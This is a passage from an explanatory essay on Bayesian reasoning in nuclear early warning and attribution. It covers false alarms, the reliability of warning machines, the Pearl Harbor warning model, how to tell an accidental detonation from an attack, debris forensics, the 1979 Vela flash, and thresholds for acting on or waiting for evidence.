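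Carter argued in 1987 that redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false reports at the same time unless they shared a way of failing (summarized in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2018). But the two best-known US false alarms, caused by a training tape in 1979 and a faulty chip in 1980, arose in computers that handled warning data after the satellites and radars had collected it. To detect such a fault, officers have to contact the satellite and radar stations directly and ask what each has detected.

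Dual phenomenology is also little help when a launch is real but harmless, as with the Norwegian rocket in 1995. To tell such a launch from an attack, officers need other evidence, such as the number of missiles, their direction or a launch notice from another government.

Software that merges data from separate sensors can undo some of the benefit of having them. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes Chinese military research on using machine learning to combine satellite and radar data into one verdict. Merging can reduce the effect of noise in one sensor and keep the system working if another fails, but it can also make the verdict hard to trace to its sources. An officer who sees only "attack, 99 percent" can't tell whether two sensors agreed or one very strong signal outweighed a weak one.

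Richter and Tom think China probably lacks a firm requirement for two kinds of sensor, though they acknowledge that outsiders cannot be very confident about this. They would see separate assessments for each kind of sensor as a sign of such a requirement. A fused verdict could still be useful if shown beside the separate assessments.

Cruise missiles and bombers give off much weaker infrared signals than ballistic missiles, so they are harder to confirm with two kinds of sensor. An officer may have to accept evidence from only one kind or wait for more.

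### Doubt about the machine itself

All the likelihood ratios so far assume that somebody has described the system correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine what happens when that assumption may be false. They imagine a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is really the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is:

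P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Ord and colleagues argue that one in 1,000 is a plausible rate of serious flaws. They cite a study that estimated medical journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all journals faced the scrutiny given to the leading ones. They also note that doubt about an argument lowers very high probability estimates, just as it raises very low ones. This applies to a machine's "99.9 percent".

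To apply the formula to a warning, let A mean that the machine is working properly. The probability of X if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues find the hardest term to estimate, is then fairly easy to estimate. A broken machine's alarm carries no information, so the chance of attack is the same as it was before the alarm. The probability that the machine is broken is harder to estimate. It has to be judged given that the machine has just raised an alarm, and this can be far higher than the average failure rate.

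A hypothetical machine shows how large the difference can be. When it works, it detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in ten million. It is broken on one day in 10,000 and raises an alarm on half of those days. The yearly chance of attack is still 0.1 percent. Over ten million days, or about 27,000 years, the machine would raise the following alarms.

| Source of the alarm | Number of alarms |
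|---|---|
| Real attack, machine working | 27 |
| No attack, machine working | 1 |
| Machine broken | 500 |

Of the 528 alarms, 28 come from a working machine, and 27 of those are real, so a working machine could properly display "attack, 96 percent". The other 500 come from a broken machine. The chance that the machine is broken is therefore about 95 percent after an alarm, compared with 0.01 percent on an average day, and the chance of attack is about 5 percent. An officer who put the average failure rate of 0.01 percent into the formula would still get almost 96 percent for the chance of attack.

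If the prior probability of an attack were 1 percent, this machine's alarm would still raise it to more than 99 percent. Doubt about the machine therefore matters most when an attack is very unlikely beforehand. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who rejected a false warning in 1983, had such doubts.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into theory, model and calculation. In a warning system, a calculation error might be a faulty chip, and a model error might be a wrong idea of what an attack looks like. Testing does not always find such errors. They describe one in a search routine in the standard Java libraries that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. They also cite the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, in which the weapon's designers expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15 because their model left out part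 of what lithium-7 would do.

No system can rule out its own failure, but a second source of evidence with independent weaknesses reduces the doubt. For a warning center, that source would be a second system built on different software and equipment. Running the same program on another computer could reveal a broken chip but would repeat any mistake in the program.

### The Paté-Cornell models

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a specialist in risk analysis, has worked with two co-authors on formal models for this kind of updating. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* (1995), written with Fischbeck, models the US nuclear warning system. The inputs are a prior probability of attack, signals from sensors such as satellites and radars, and the probabilities that those sensors miss an attack or give a false alert. The output is an updated probability of attack, understood as a degree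 of belief.

Because the inputs rest on so little evidence, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck call the figures potentially "fuzzy". They ask how to represent uncertainty about a probability without breaking the rules of probability, and whether that uncertainty should affect a decision with such high stakes. For example, two officers may both estimate one false alarm a year, one from decades of records and the other by guessing. They would get the same posterior from a first alarm, but after several false alarms in a month, the officer who guessed should revise the rate much further.

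Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, add time and place. Their example is the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, on December 7, 1941. The model represents a US Navy analyst who, from November 27, must judge where Japan's aircraft carriers are going and when to warn commanders. It needs the following inputs:

- **The target.** Blum and Paté-Cornell reconstructed the prior for each possible target from documents of the time. Oahu had 6.2 percent and Manila Bay in the Philippines 55.3 percent.
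- **Movement.** The model divides the Pacific into triangles and moves the carriers in half-day steps, usually toward their target.
- **Radio silence.** US stations had intercepted no radio signals from the carriers since November 26. The model gives silence a probability of 80 percent if the carriers were in home waters or on the open ocean, 50 percent near a target and 20 percent near China or certain Japanese-held islands.
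- **Reliability.** Two US listening stations had a 70 and a 90 percent chance of working. If neither worked, silence would mean nothing.
- **Costs and lead times.** A successful surprise attack on Oahu cost 100,000 times as much as an alert, and the fleet needed two days' warning.

After news that diplomacy had broken down and two Japanese task forces were assembling, the probability that the target was Oahu rose from 6.2 to 9.5 percent, and the probability that it was Manila Bay rose to 85.5 percent. The model then updated the carriers' probable position after each half-day of silence. It recommended an alert for Oahu on December 2, five days before the attack.

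Naval intelligence mistakenly took the carriers' radio silence as a sign that they were still in port. The probability given to silence was the same whether the carriers were in port or crossing the open ocean, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations was 1, and the silence should not have favored either.

The model treats sources that depend on each other as a single source with several possible levels of reliability, which prevents double counting. When a source sends a new report, the model can also revise the estimated reliability of that source's earlier reports. This requires much more computation. The example needed about 14,000 probability estimates, although simple rules generated most of them.

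The alert is less impressive because Blum and Paté-Cornell knew where the carriers had gone. They included Oahu as a target even though the Army analysis they used for the list of Japanese objectives did not mention Hawaii. They also found no record of how commanders weighed the harm of an attack against the burden of an alert, so they chose the values themselves. With a ratio of 100,000 to one, even a very small probability justifies an alert. As late as December 6, the model's probability of an attack on Oahu within a week was only 2.5 percent.

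An alert to put ships to sea also has far less serious consequences than a nuclear launch, so the example supports taking precautions on a low probability but not retaliating on one.

### How much depends on the prior

Critics can fairly object that any prior for nuclear attack is guesswork, because nobody has observed enough nuclear wars to calculate a frequency. The running example shows that this prior can matter more than the sensor data. *What Are the Odds* (2013), a viewpoint in the *Nonproliferation Review*, argues that scarce data are a reason to use Bayesian methods, because classical statistics is "woefully inadequate" for estimates from so few cases.

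Barrett and colleagues, for example, estimated the probability that leaders would launch after a mistaken warning reached them. With no data, they treat every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 percent. There is one known case of such a warning in a calm period, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when Russian leaders did not launch. Counting it lowers the average to 33 percent.

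The method makes good use of a single case, but its answer still depends heavily on the starting assumption. There was no nuclear attack in the 77 years after a second country acquired nuclear weapons, and the same formula applied to those years gives a 1.3 percent chance of attack in the next year. That is 13 times the figure in the running example, and it comes mostly from assuming at the start that all values are equally likely.

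A practical response is to try a range of priors and see whether the conclusion changes, which is a simple form of sensitivity analysis. Barrett and colleagues do this on a larger scale by describing uncertain inputs as ranges and drawing values from them many times by computer. They also repeat the analysis on the assumption that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm periods. A short table is enough for the running example.

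| Prior probability of attack that day | Probability after one alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 365,000 (the quiet year) | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 27% |
| 0.28% | 50% |
| 1% | 78% |
| 10% | 98% |

In the quiet year, even a large disagreement changes little. With the 1.3 percent yearly figure, the alarm would mean a 1.2 percent chance of attack, which is still a probable false alarm. In a crisis, however, one adviser might put the day's prior at 0.1 percent and another at 10 percent, and the same alarm would then mean anything from 27 to 98 percent. Reporting only the middle value of 78 would hide a serious disagreement. The table also gives the advisers a narrower question to argue about, namely whether the chance of attack that day was above or below 0.28 percent. (How high a probability should be before anyone acts on it is a separate matter.)

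A low prior can also lead an analyst to miss a real surprise attack. Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that their analyst would not have given a high probability to an attack on Pearl Harbor by December 7, because the prior for Oahu was so low. An error in the prior carries through to the model's result, and the model cannot detect it. When Blum and Paté-Cornell gave all targets equal priors, the probability of an attack on Manila Bay by December 11 fell from 71 to 16 percent. The model also can't warn of an attack that nobody thought to include.

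In nuclear warning, an enemy can also choose when to attack. If officers are known to dismiss alarms in quiet periods, those periods become a better time to strike. A prior based on years of peace can't fully account for an opponent who exploits the officers' reliance on it.

Further evidence can overcome a low prior if it is independent and arrives in time. In the quiet year, the chance of attack is 0.1 percent after the satellite alarm and 9 percent after the radar confirms it. Another independent source with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise it to 91 percent. If the sources share a fault, the probability may never rise that far. In Blair's timeline, radar confirmation doesn't come until 10 to 15 minutes after launch, so the officers would lose much of the available time before they believed the warning.

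Blum and Paté-Cornell say that warnings should cover every serious possibility and its consequences, not only the most likely one. On December 5, their model gave about a half percent chance of an attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor within four days. They suggest that commanders who saw this figure rising might have sent the ships to sea, even while still believing that the carriers were going somewhere else.

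## Telling an accidental nuclear detonation from an attack

Once officers are certain that a nuclear weapon has exploded, they can rule out a faulty sensor and must compare explanations for the explosion. They have almost no past cases to guide them, since there is no known accidental nuclear detonation and the only nuclear attacks are the two of 1945. Analysts must therefore reason from how weapons work, where states keep them and what an attacker would be trying to achieve.

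### From the flash to the number of explosions

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere gives off a double flash. The fireball is briefly very bright, then the shock wave makes the surrounding air opaque and hides it, and as that air cools the light gets through again. The interval between the flashes depends on the yield, so a satellite can help estimate the size of the explosion almost at once. The same weapon would produce the same flash in an accident or an attack, so the flash isn't evidence for either.

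The height of the explosion is more informative. Attackers often set a weapon to explode in the air because the blast then covers a wider area, while most accidents would happen on the ground or aboard a ship. An explosion high above a country is therefore strong evidence of an attack if none of that country's own weapons was in flight. A ground explosion could be either an accident or an attack.

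Seismic waves arrive within minutes, while sound in the air takes about an hour to travel 1,000 kilometers. According to Chichester, the international network that monitors nuclear testing will have 170 seismic stations and 60 infrasound stations, which detect sound too low for people to hear, when complete. These stations improve estimates of a detonation's location and yield but cannot show whether it was intended.

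A missile or aircraft track that ends at the explosion is the strongest evidence available in the first minutes. It practically rules out an accident in a local weapon store, although somebody may have launched the missile by mistake or without authority. The absence of a track is weaker evidence. US satellites and radars would be very unlikely to miss a ballistic missile from another continent, but they could miss a low-flying cruise missile, and a bomb hidden in a lorry leaves no track.

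The location of a detonation helps distinguish an accident from an attack because accidents happen where weapons are. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes frequent accidents on Soviet submarines, three of which sank with a total of 25 nuclear weapons. In 1977, people loading a missile onto a submarine in Kamchatka damaged the missile's fuel tanks. The missile caught fire and exploded, and its nuclear warhead landed in the water undamaged. Two armed missiles also exploded in their silos in 1967. But Soviet bombers did not patrol with nuclear weapons, so a nuclear explosion under a bomber's flight path would have been hard to explain as a Soviet accident.

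An explosion at a weapons depot, a submarine port or a missile base is evidence of an accident, and one in a city center far from any weapons transport route is strong evidence against one. But weapon bases are also the first targets of an attack meant to disarm a country. Such an attack would need many explosions, so their number helps distinguish it from an accident. Two explosions hundreds of kilometers apart in the same hour would all but rule out an accident, but two at the same depot could still be one, because a single fire could reach several weapons. In the first hour, a count of one is provisional because other weapons may still be on their way.

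### Weapon safety and the size of the explosion

Most modern nuclear weapons contain plutonium surrounded by ordinary high explosive. To cause a full nuclear explosion, the explosive has to squeeze the plutonium evenly from all sides. A crash, a fire or a bullet would normally set off the explosive at one point, which would push the plutonium out of shape and scatter it.

US nuclear weapons must meet a requirement called one-point safety, which means that if the high explosive goes off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT must be no more than one in a million. A 10-kiloton explosion is over five million times as large as that limit. When US bombers crashed near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, the high explosive in several hydrogen bombs went off and spread plutonium over the surrounding area, but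 none produced a nuclear explosion.

A weapon could also explode because a fault sends the firing signal to its detonators. To prevent this, designers include parts that fail safely in a fire and switches that close only after sensing conditions such as the acceleration of a missile flight. Under US criteria from 1968, the chance of a premature nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident.

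These figures are design requirements, not observed frequencies, and some older weapons did not meet them. In a 1957 US safety test called Pascal-A, scientists expected a yield equal to a pound or two of TNT and got about 55 tons. Outsiders know much less about the safety of Indian, Pakistani or North Korean weapons.

A yield of tens or hundreds of tons could therefore come from an accident with a less safe design, a terrorist bomb that partly failed, or a weapon built to be small. A yield of many kilotons suggests that the detonators fired as intended, which favors a deliberate act by someone. An accident would then require a failure in the firing system.

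Once a nuclear explosion has happened, the probability that it was an accident depends on how likely an accident was compared with an attack. Safety design makes accidents unlikely, but an unannounced attack with a single bomb is unlikely too, so "one in a million" is not the probability that a particular explosion was an accident. The following table compares the two for an imaginary country, starting with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of attack and a 0.001 percent yearly chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. All the figures are guesses that show the method.

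| Evidence | Probability if an accident | Probability if an attack | Chance of an accident afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear explosion has occurred | – | – | 1% |
| Only one explosion in the first hour | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| It was at a weapons depot | 90% | 10% of single-bomb attacks | 64% |
| Nobody detected a missile or aircraft | 100% | 30% of single-bomb attacks on depots | 86% |
| The yield was several kilotons | 10% | 90% | 40% |

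The first three pieces of evidence make an initially unlikely explanation the leading one, but the yield then makes it doubtful again. The table omits unauthorized use, although sabotage by insiders would explain a large explosion at a depot at least as well as an attack from abroad would.

In a crisis, the same evidence would lead to a different conclusion. Suppose the chance of an attack that day is 1 percent, and moving weapons has made an accident ten times as likely as usual. After the first three pieces of evidence, the chance that the detonation was an accident would be only about 1.6 percent, and after taking the yield into account, about 0.2 percent.

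### Missing weapons, intercepted messages and claims

The National Research Council expects a president to ask, among other questions, "Was it ours?" after a nuclear explosion. A government can begin to answer by counting its weapons. If it can account for all of them, it can rule out an accident with one of its own. If one is missing, it may have exploded by accident, or somebody may have stolen it or used it without authority. If the explosion destroyed the storage site, staff have to rely on records of what was inside. A rival government cannot check any of this and may not believe what it is told.

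An intercepted order to attack, sent before the explosion, would be very strong evidence of an attack. Intercepted signs of surprise among a rival's commanders would be weaker evidence that the rival did not attack, because a careful attacker could fake them or keep most commanders ignorant of the plan.

Denials are very weak evidence, since the guilty and the innocent both issue them. According to the National Interest article, North Korea denied responsibility for the 2010 sinking of a South Korean warship, which killed 46 people, despite strong evidence against it. States deny accidents too. Russia still denies responsibility for a 2017 release of radioactive ruthenium, although two national laboratories traced it to Russia. A terrorist group's claim of responsibility is also weak evidence unless it includes details that only the bombers could know.

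### Two stray missiles in 2022

Two incidents with non-nuclear missiles show how governments assess such early evidence. On the evening of March 9, 2022, Pakistan's air force tracked a fast object from northern India that turned toward Pakistan and crossed the border. It crashed near Mian Channu less than four minutes later and killed nobody. The next day, Pakistan's military spokesman announced that an unarmed supersonic projectile had come from India and asked for an explanation. India said on March 11 that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had led to the accidental firing of a missile.

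Radar tracking had shown within minutes where the missile came from. It was a single missile with no warhead, no attack followed, and the two countries were not in an acute crisis, all of which suggested an accident. Pakistan still questioned India's account and asked for a joint investigation. An Indian inquiry later found that officers had departed from standard procedures, so the first official statement was right that the launch was an accident but misleading about its cause.

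The early reports were worse in the second incident. On November 15, 2022, while Russia was firing many missiles at Ukraine, an explosion killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. The Associated Press, citing a US intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, a NATO member. Ukraine's president also blamed Russia. Poland's foreign ministry described the missile as Russian-made, but this was weak evidence of who had fired it because Ukraine also used Soviet-designed air defense missiles.

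Within hours, President Biden said that the missile's trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day, Poland's president and NATO's secretary general said that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defense missile and that they saw no sign of a deliberate attack. The Associated Press withdrew its report. Ukraine disputed this account, but Polish experts later examined the wreckage and reached the same conclusion, according to Polish press reports in 2023. That type of missile has too short a range to have come from Russian positions.

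Russia was a reasonable first suspect, since it was firing dozens of missiles that afternoon. Investigators corrected the error using the missile's trajectory, which was evidence of where it was launched in a way that its place of manufacture was not. After a nuclear explosion, there may be no trajectory to examine, and investigators would have to work mostly from debris.

### What the debris can establish

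The forensic timetable below comes from *Nuclear Forensics: Role, State of the Art, Program Needs* (May, Abedin-Zadeh and colleagues, 2008), a report by a working group of the American Physical Society (APS) and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS).

| Question | Time after the explosion | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Was the explosion nuclear? | An hour or less | Visual, seismic and radiation evidence |
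| Was the fuel uranium or plutonium? | Hours to days | Possibly measurements in the field |
| How old is the material, and how was it produced? | A week to months | Repeated laboratory analysis |
| What was the design of the device? | Weeks to months | Reconstruction from the debris |

These times depend on trained teams reaching the site promptly and getting samples safely to a laboratory. May and colleagues warn that delays in access or transport would lengthen them, and that early results will probably need revision. The National Research Council found in 2010 that the US timeline for such analysis was longer than desired, even though the laboratories in the exercises it reviewed had advance notice and relatively good data. Later improvements have shortened the timeline, but the National Academies warned in 2021 that the capability would decline without steady support.

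Debris can help show whether a detonation was an accident. Dunlop and Smith explain that scientists can work out how efficiently a weapon exploded by comparing the fuel that did not split with the fragments of the fuel that did. If an advanced design exploded very inefficiently, that would suggest the plutonium was not squeezed evenly, which would make an accident more likely. If the debris also matched the design of weapons kept at the site, a bomb brought in from abroad would become unlikely. Neither result would rule out a saboteur who knew how to set off only part of the high explosive.

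Laboratories can trace material to a particular country only by comparing it with samples or data from that country, which governments guard closely. Often laboratories can only rule out a source. Dunlop and Smith think this is valuable because it could clear an innocent state.

Even a good comparison may depend on features that an explosion destroys. Chichester describes an exercise in which laboratories from 19 countries and one international organization examined two batches of uranium pellets made from the same source materials. The isotopes (different forms of an element) were too similar to tell the batches apart, but the laboratories could distinguish them by physical features and impurities. A detonation would leave no intact pellets to examine.

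The country that produced the material may also have had nothing to do with the explosion. A thief could have taken it, or an official could have sold it. May and colleagues note that bomb makers may obtain materials without the source country's knowledge, or without its knowing their purpose. Investigators would need witnesses, financial records or intercepted messages to tell theft from a secret gift. (Whether a state is liable for a weapon it failed to guard is a legal question.)

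A government could not easily stop other countries from sampling the debris from a detonation on its territory. Dunlop and Smith estimate that the plume from a bomb in Moscow would take about 24 hours to reach Kazakhstan, where other scientists could sample it. Independent results would make a finding of accident more believable to rivals, although laboratories that all lacked the same reference samples could make the same mistake.

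### Leaders who cannot wait for the laboratory

In August 2009, about 30 intelligence analysts, police officers, scientists and other specialists met in Arizona to study this problem and act out several cases. Their findings are in ODNI's *Transforming Nuclear Attribution* (2009), which the government released in 2014 with roughly half the text blacked out. The participants thought leaders would "almost certainly" have to respond faster than forensic, technical and police work could proceed.

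They feared that people would fill this gap by settling on the "usual suspects", as happened after two US bombings. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, many people at first assumed that the bomber was a man from the Middle East, but he was American. After the bombing at the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, investigators wrongly suspected a security guard because he seemed to fit a profile. In Bayesian terms, both errors began with a prior that was too confident. People then pay less attention to evidence that should change such a prior, because they tend to read ambiguous facts in the light of what they already believe.

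The participants were confident that US agencies would eventually identify those behind a nuclear attack, but "far less confident" of "meaningful, rapid success", in a passage quoted in *Nuclear Attribution and Hot Cognition* (Aftergood, 2014). They also thought the hardest message for leaders to accept would be that a definite answer might never come.

One of their proposals was to borrow the standards of proof that US courts use, which run from "preponderance of the evidence" to "beyond a reasonable doubt". Intelligence analysts, police and scientists each express uncertainty in their own terms, and the legal standards would give them a common scale, with graver responses requiring stronger proof. Tying the response to the strength of the evidence is sensible, but a government that does not retaliate, unlike a court that acquits for lack of evidence, still has to protect itself against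 a second bomb.

The workshop drew its conclusions from role play, earlier research and past cases, so it did not measure the size of the gap or how often leaders would misjudge. Another weakness of the list of usual suspects is that it contains only possible culprits, so investigators who start with it may never consider that a nuclear detonation was an accident.

### The Vela flash

May and colleagues recommended a panel of scientists and senior officials that would tell leaders, after an explosion, what was known and how confidently. The White House set up a scientific panel of this kind in 1979, and its conclusion is still disputed.

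Early on September 22, 1979, local time, the US satellite Vela 6911 detected a double flash from somewhere in an area 3,000 miles across that included parts of the South Atlantic and the Indian Ocean. Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, and other data had confirmed that each was a nuclear explosion, according to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006).

A record of 41 out of 41 rules out error rates above about 7 percent, by the same calculation as for alarms that were always right. But France and China had tested bombs in the atmosphere for much of that period, so real flashes were more common then than by 1979. The satellite was also more than two years past its design lifetime.

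The satellite's two light sensors differed in sensitivity, but the ratio between their readings should have been the same for every explosion. During the second flash, the ratio was different. A distant explosion lights both sensors alike, while a small object close by can light one more than the other. The White House panel, led by the engineer Jack Ruina, suggested that a meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off particles that reflected sunlight. In May 1980 it concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion.

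*New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) describes a CIA-sponsored panel that in October 1979 found the signals "consistent with" a nuclear explosion. That phrase doesn't indicate how well they fitted other explanations. In the same month, the physicist Richard Garwin wrote that he would bet two to one on an explosion, a probability of 67 percent. He then joined the White House panel and signed its opposite conclusion. It is unknown when and why he changed his mind.

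Critics of the panel produced far more extreme numbers. Researchers at SRI International estimated that a pair of meteoroids would produce such a signal once in a billion years. Two analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency put the chance that a single meteoroid had caused it at less than one in 100 billion.

These figures count against the meteoroid explanation but do not give the probability of a bomb, because something else could have caused the signal. The light sensors had reacted hundreds of thousands of times to lightning, cosmic particles and sunlight. If one reaction in a million looked like a nuclear explosion, 300,000 reactions would give a 26 percent chance of at least one misleading signal. Guy Barasch, a scientist at Los Alamos, rejected this kind of explanation and thought the light of a nuclear explosion was unmistakable.

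The search for other evidence gave mixed results:

- **Debris.** Aircraft found none, and a report of fallout in New Zealand rainwater was a false alarm.
- **Other satellites.** None recorded the double flash. A Los Alamos study suggested that the explosion was outside their view or that clouds had weakened the light.
- **The upper atmosphere.** A radio observatory in Puerto Rico detected an unusual disturbance. The Defense Intelligence Agency analysts gave at most a 2 percent probability that it coincided with the flash by chance.
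- **Underwater sound.** The Naval Research Laboratory traced signals to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, which belong to South Africa. Jack Varona of the Defense Intelligence Agency described them as unique to nuclear explosions at sea.

Varona thought the weight of the evidence pointed to a nuclear event. A State Department memorandum, *Naval Research Laboratory NRL Analysis of Data Relevant to 22 September 1979* (Martin, 1980), records that Varona called the White House panel's report a whitewash due to political considerations. There was certainly a motive for a whitewash, since a confirmed Israeli test could have endangered the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel that President Carter had just negotiated. In the 2009 workshop's cases, by contrast, leaders would be under pressure to find someone to blame after the explosion, so political pressure can push an attribution in either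 direction.

Later work has mostly supported the view that the flash came from a nuclear test. Burr and Cohen agree, citing a Los Alamos scientist's analysis suggesting that the satellite's sensors had worked correctly. They think Israel probably carried out the test, possibly with South African help. Another study found radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep that was consistent with fallout from a small explosion, though the National Interest article calls it controversial. The flash and the underwater sound are different physical signals, so together they are much stronger evidence than either alone. But the Navy's report was still classified in 2016, so outsiders could not check it.

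The Director of Central Intelligence's *The 22 September 1979 Event* (1979), which assumed that a nuclear explosion had occurred, discussed an accidental detonation first and then secret tests. US officials had ruled out a submarine reactor accident because it did not fit the signal, but they were less definite about a warhead exploding by accident aboard a ship. Without debris, a wreck or a missing weapon, they had little evidence to distinguish such an accident from a test.

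### Presuming that a single detonation is an accident

When evidence is this slow and uncertain, a government could decide in advance to treat a single explosion as an accident until it learns otherwise. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have left a single missile launch, or even a single nuclear detonation, unanswered, presumably because they would have considered it accidental. This claim rests on one 2002 interview with Gennady Khromov and does not prove that a written rule existed.

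It does fit what is known of Soviet procedure. After a warning, leaders could send a preliminary command that made it technically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory to confirm the attack, and the leaders could still decide not to respond. They could wait because they expected enough weapons to survive. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which planners expected to lose about 85 percent of their mobile launchers in an attack but still to destroy 80 targets in the United States with the rest.

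Russia may not follow the same practice today. Since 2020, its published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. But Podvig thinks the basic procedures have probably stayed the same, because the reasons for them have not changed.

Experts differ on how dangerous a single accident would be. Podvig expects that in most cases it would not lead to nuclear escalation. Two US nuclear security officials, writing in the National Interest, worry that Indian or Pakistani leaders might assume they were under attack and retaliate at once. Both could be right, because waiting to respond is less risky for a state with thousands of warheads spread over a continent than for one with a small arsenal at a few sites, which could lose much of it in one explosion.

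The presumption is too broad as a statement about probability. In the imaginary country, before anyone knew the yield, an accident was the more likely explanation for a single explosion at a depot in calm times, but not in a crisis. For a single explosion in a capital city with no weapons nearby, an accident would be a poor guess at any time. A narrower rule would be to presume an accident only when the explosion is on the ground at a known weapon site, nothing was flying toward it, and no other explosion follows.

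An attacker who knew that rule could try to satisfy it. He could smuggle a bomb to the gates of a submarine base or send one low-flying cruise missile, then express shock and offer help. He might destroy an important command post or several submarines in port while his victim waited for laboratory results. If the victim did nothing, he could try again some months later, though each new explosion would seem a little less like an accident.

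The gain from such a trick is limited if the victim has other forces that can survive. One bomb cannot disarm a large nuclear power, and debris or an informer may later expose the attacker. The trick works much better if the presumption of an accident also stops the victim from taking precautions. Leaders can put off retaliation while they move submarines out to sea, disperse aircraft and search for a second bomb. They can wait even if they doubt it was an accident, as long as they judge that they will still be able to respond later.

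A government whose weapon has exploded by accident can make it easier for others to wait by saying so immediately, keeping its other forces where rivals can see that they are not preparing to attack, and letting foreign scientists take samples. After its missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, India took two days to explain what had happened.

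## Choosing to act, to wait or to take a step that can be undone

On the crisis day in the running example, one alarm raised the chance of attack to 78 percent. Whether that is enough to launch missiles depends on how bad each mistake would be and on whether there is time to learn more.

### The threshold for action

Let F be the extra loss from acting on a false alarm, compared with not acting. Let M be the extra loss from not acting in a real attack, compared with acting. If p is the probability of attack, acting has an expected extra loss of (1 − p) × F, and not acting has one of p × M. Acting is the better choice when p × M is larger, which happens when

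p > F / (F + M)

M is only what the country gains by launching missiles now instead of later. It excludes the damage done by warheads already on their way, because launching does not stop them. It is easy to include that damage by mistake and set M too high.

Suppose F is 100, because launching when there was no attack would start a nuclear war, and M is 1, because submarines could still retaliate the next day. The threshold is then 100/101, or about 99 percent. A country that would lose its only means of retaliation might consider the two mistakes equally bad, which gives a threshold of 50 percent. The threshold depends on the stakes, so better software cannot supply it. Even a perfectly calibrated 95 percent probability of attack is below the first country's threshold and above the second's.

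Written in odds, the rule is p / (1 − p) > F / M, which lets officers work out in advance how much evidence they need. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe's *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* calls that amount the critical likelihood ratio, which is F / M divided by the prior odds. On the crisis day the prior odds are 1 to 99, so a threshold of about 99 percent requires a likelihood ratio of about 9,900.

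| Evidence on the crisis day | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of attack | Above 50%? | Above 99%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm alone | 361 | 78% | Yes | No |
| Alarm and a radar with a shared fault | 1,700 | 94.6% | Yes | No |
| Alarm and the program's "95 percent" | 6,900 | 98.6% | Yes | No |
| Alarm and an independent radar | 36,000 | 99.7% | Yes | Yes |

A screen without decimals would show 98.6 percent as 99 percent, although 98.6 is still below the threshold. In the quiet year, the critical likelihood ratio would be about 36 million, but the alarm, the program and an independent radar together reach only about 690,000.

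The prior that Standley and his co-authors chose is less convincing than their rule. They base it on the history of wars between states since 1816, which gives an 8.8 percent chance each year that somebody attacks a NATO country. That is 88 times the figure in the running example, and none of those wars began with a nuclear attack. They also assume that sensors never miss an attack, which simplifies the calculation but leaves out one of the two errors a warning system can make.

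### What waiting is worth

A leader who doubts an alarm can often wait for more evidence. Suppose the chance of attack is 10 percent and a second sensor will report in five minutes. This sensor detects practically every real attack and gives a false report in one case in 1,000, so a positive report has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. A positive report would raise the chance of attack to about 99.1 percent, and a negative one would lower it almost to zero.

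The table shows the expected extra loss from three plans, before counting any cost of the delay.

| Plan | Can retaliate later (F = 100, M = 1) | Cannot retaliate later (F = 100, M = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 90 | 90 |
| Never launch | 0.1 | 10 |
| Wait, and launch only if the sensor confirms | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The country that can retaliate later has little to gain from a launch, so waiting for the sensor is barely better for it than never launching. The sensor reduces the expected loss from 10 to 0.09 for the country that cannot retaliate later.

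A country that delays may lose missiles to incoming warheads. This loss occurs only in a real attack, so if the probability of attack is 10 percent, the expected loss is a tenth of the full loss. The country that cannot retaliate later should therefore wait unless it would lose more than 99 of the 100 units at stake by waiting five minutes. If the probability were 60 percent, it should wait unless it would lose more than about 67.

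More evidence is useful only if it could change the decision. A report from a weaker sensor, with a likelihood ratio of 10, would raise the probability from 10 to 53 percent. A president who would act only at 99 percent would gain nothing by waiting for that report alone, though several such reports together might reach the threshold.

Statisticians call this kind of repeated decision sequential testing. Abraham Wald developed it during the Second World War, when inspectors of military supplies used it to stop testing early if the first few items were clearly good or clearly bad. After each piece of evidence, the decision-maker compares the probability with two limits. He acts if it is above the upper limit, dismisses the alarm if it is below the lower limit, and waits if it is between them. The limits are far apart while waiting does little harm and useful evidence is due soon. They move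 closer together as the deadline approaches and meet at F / (F + M) when no more evidence can arrive in time.

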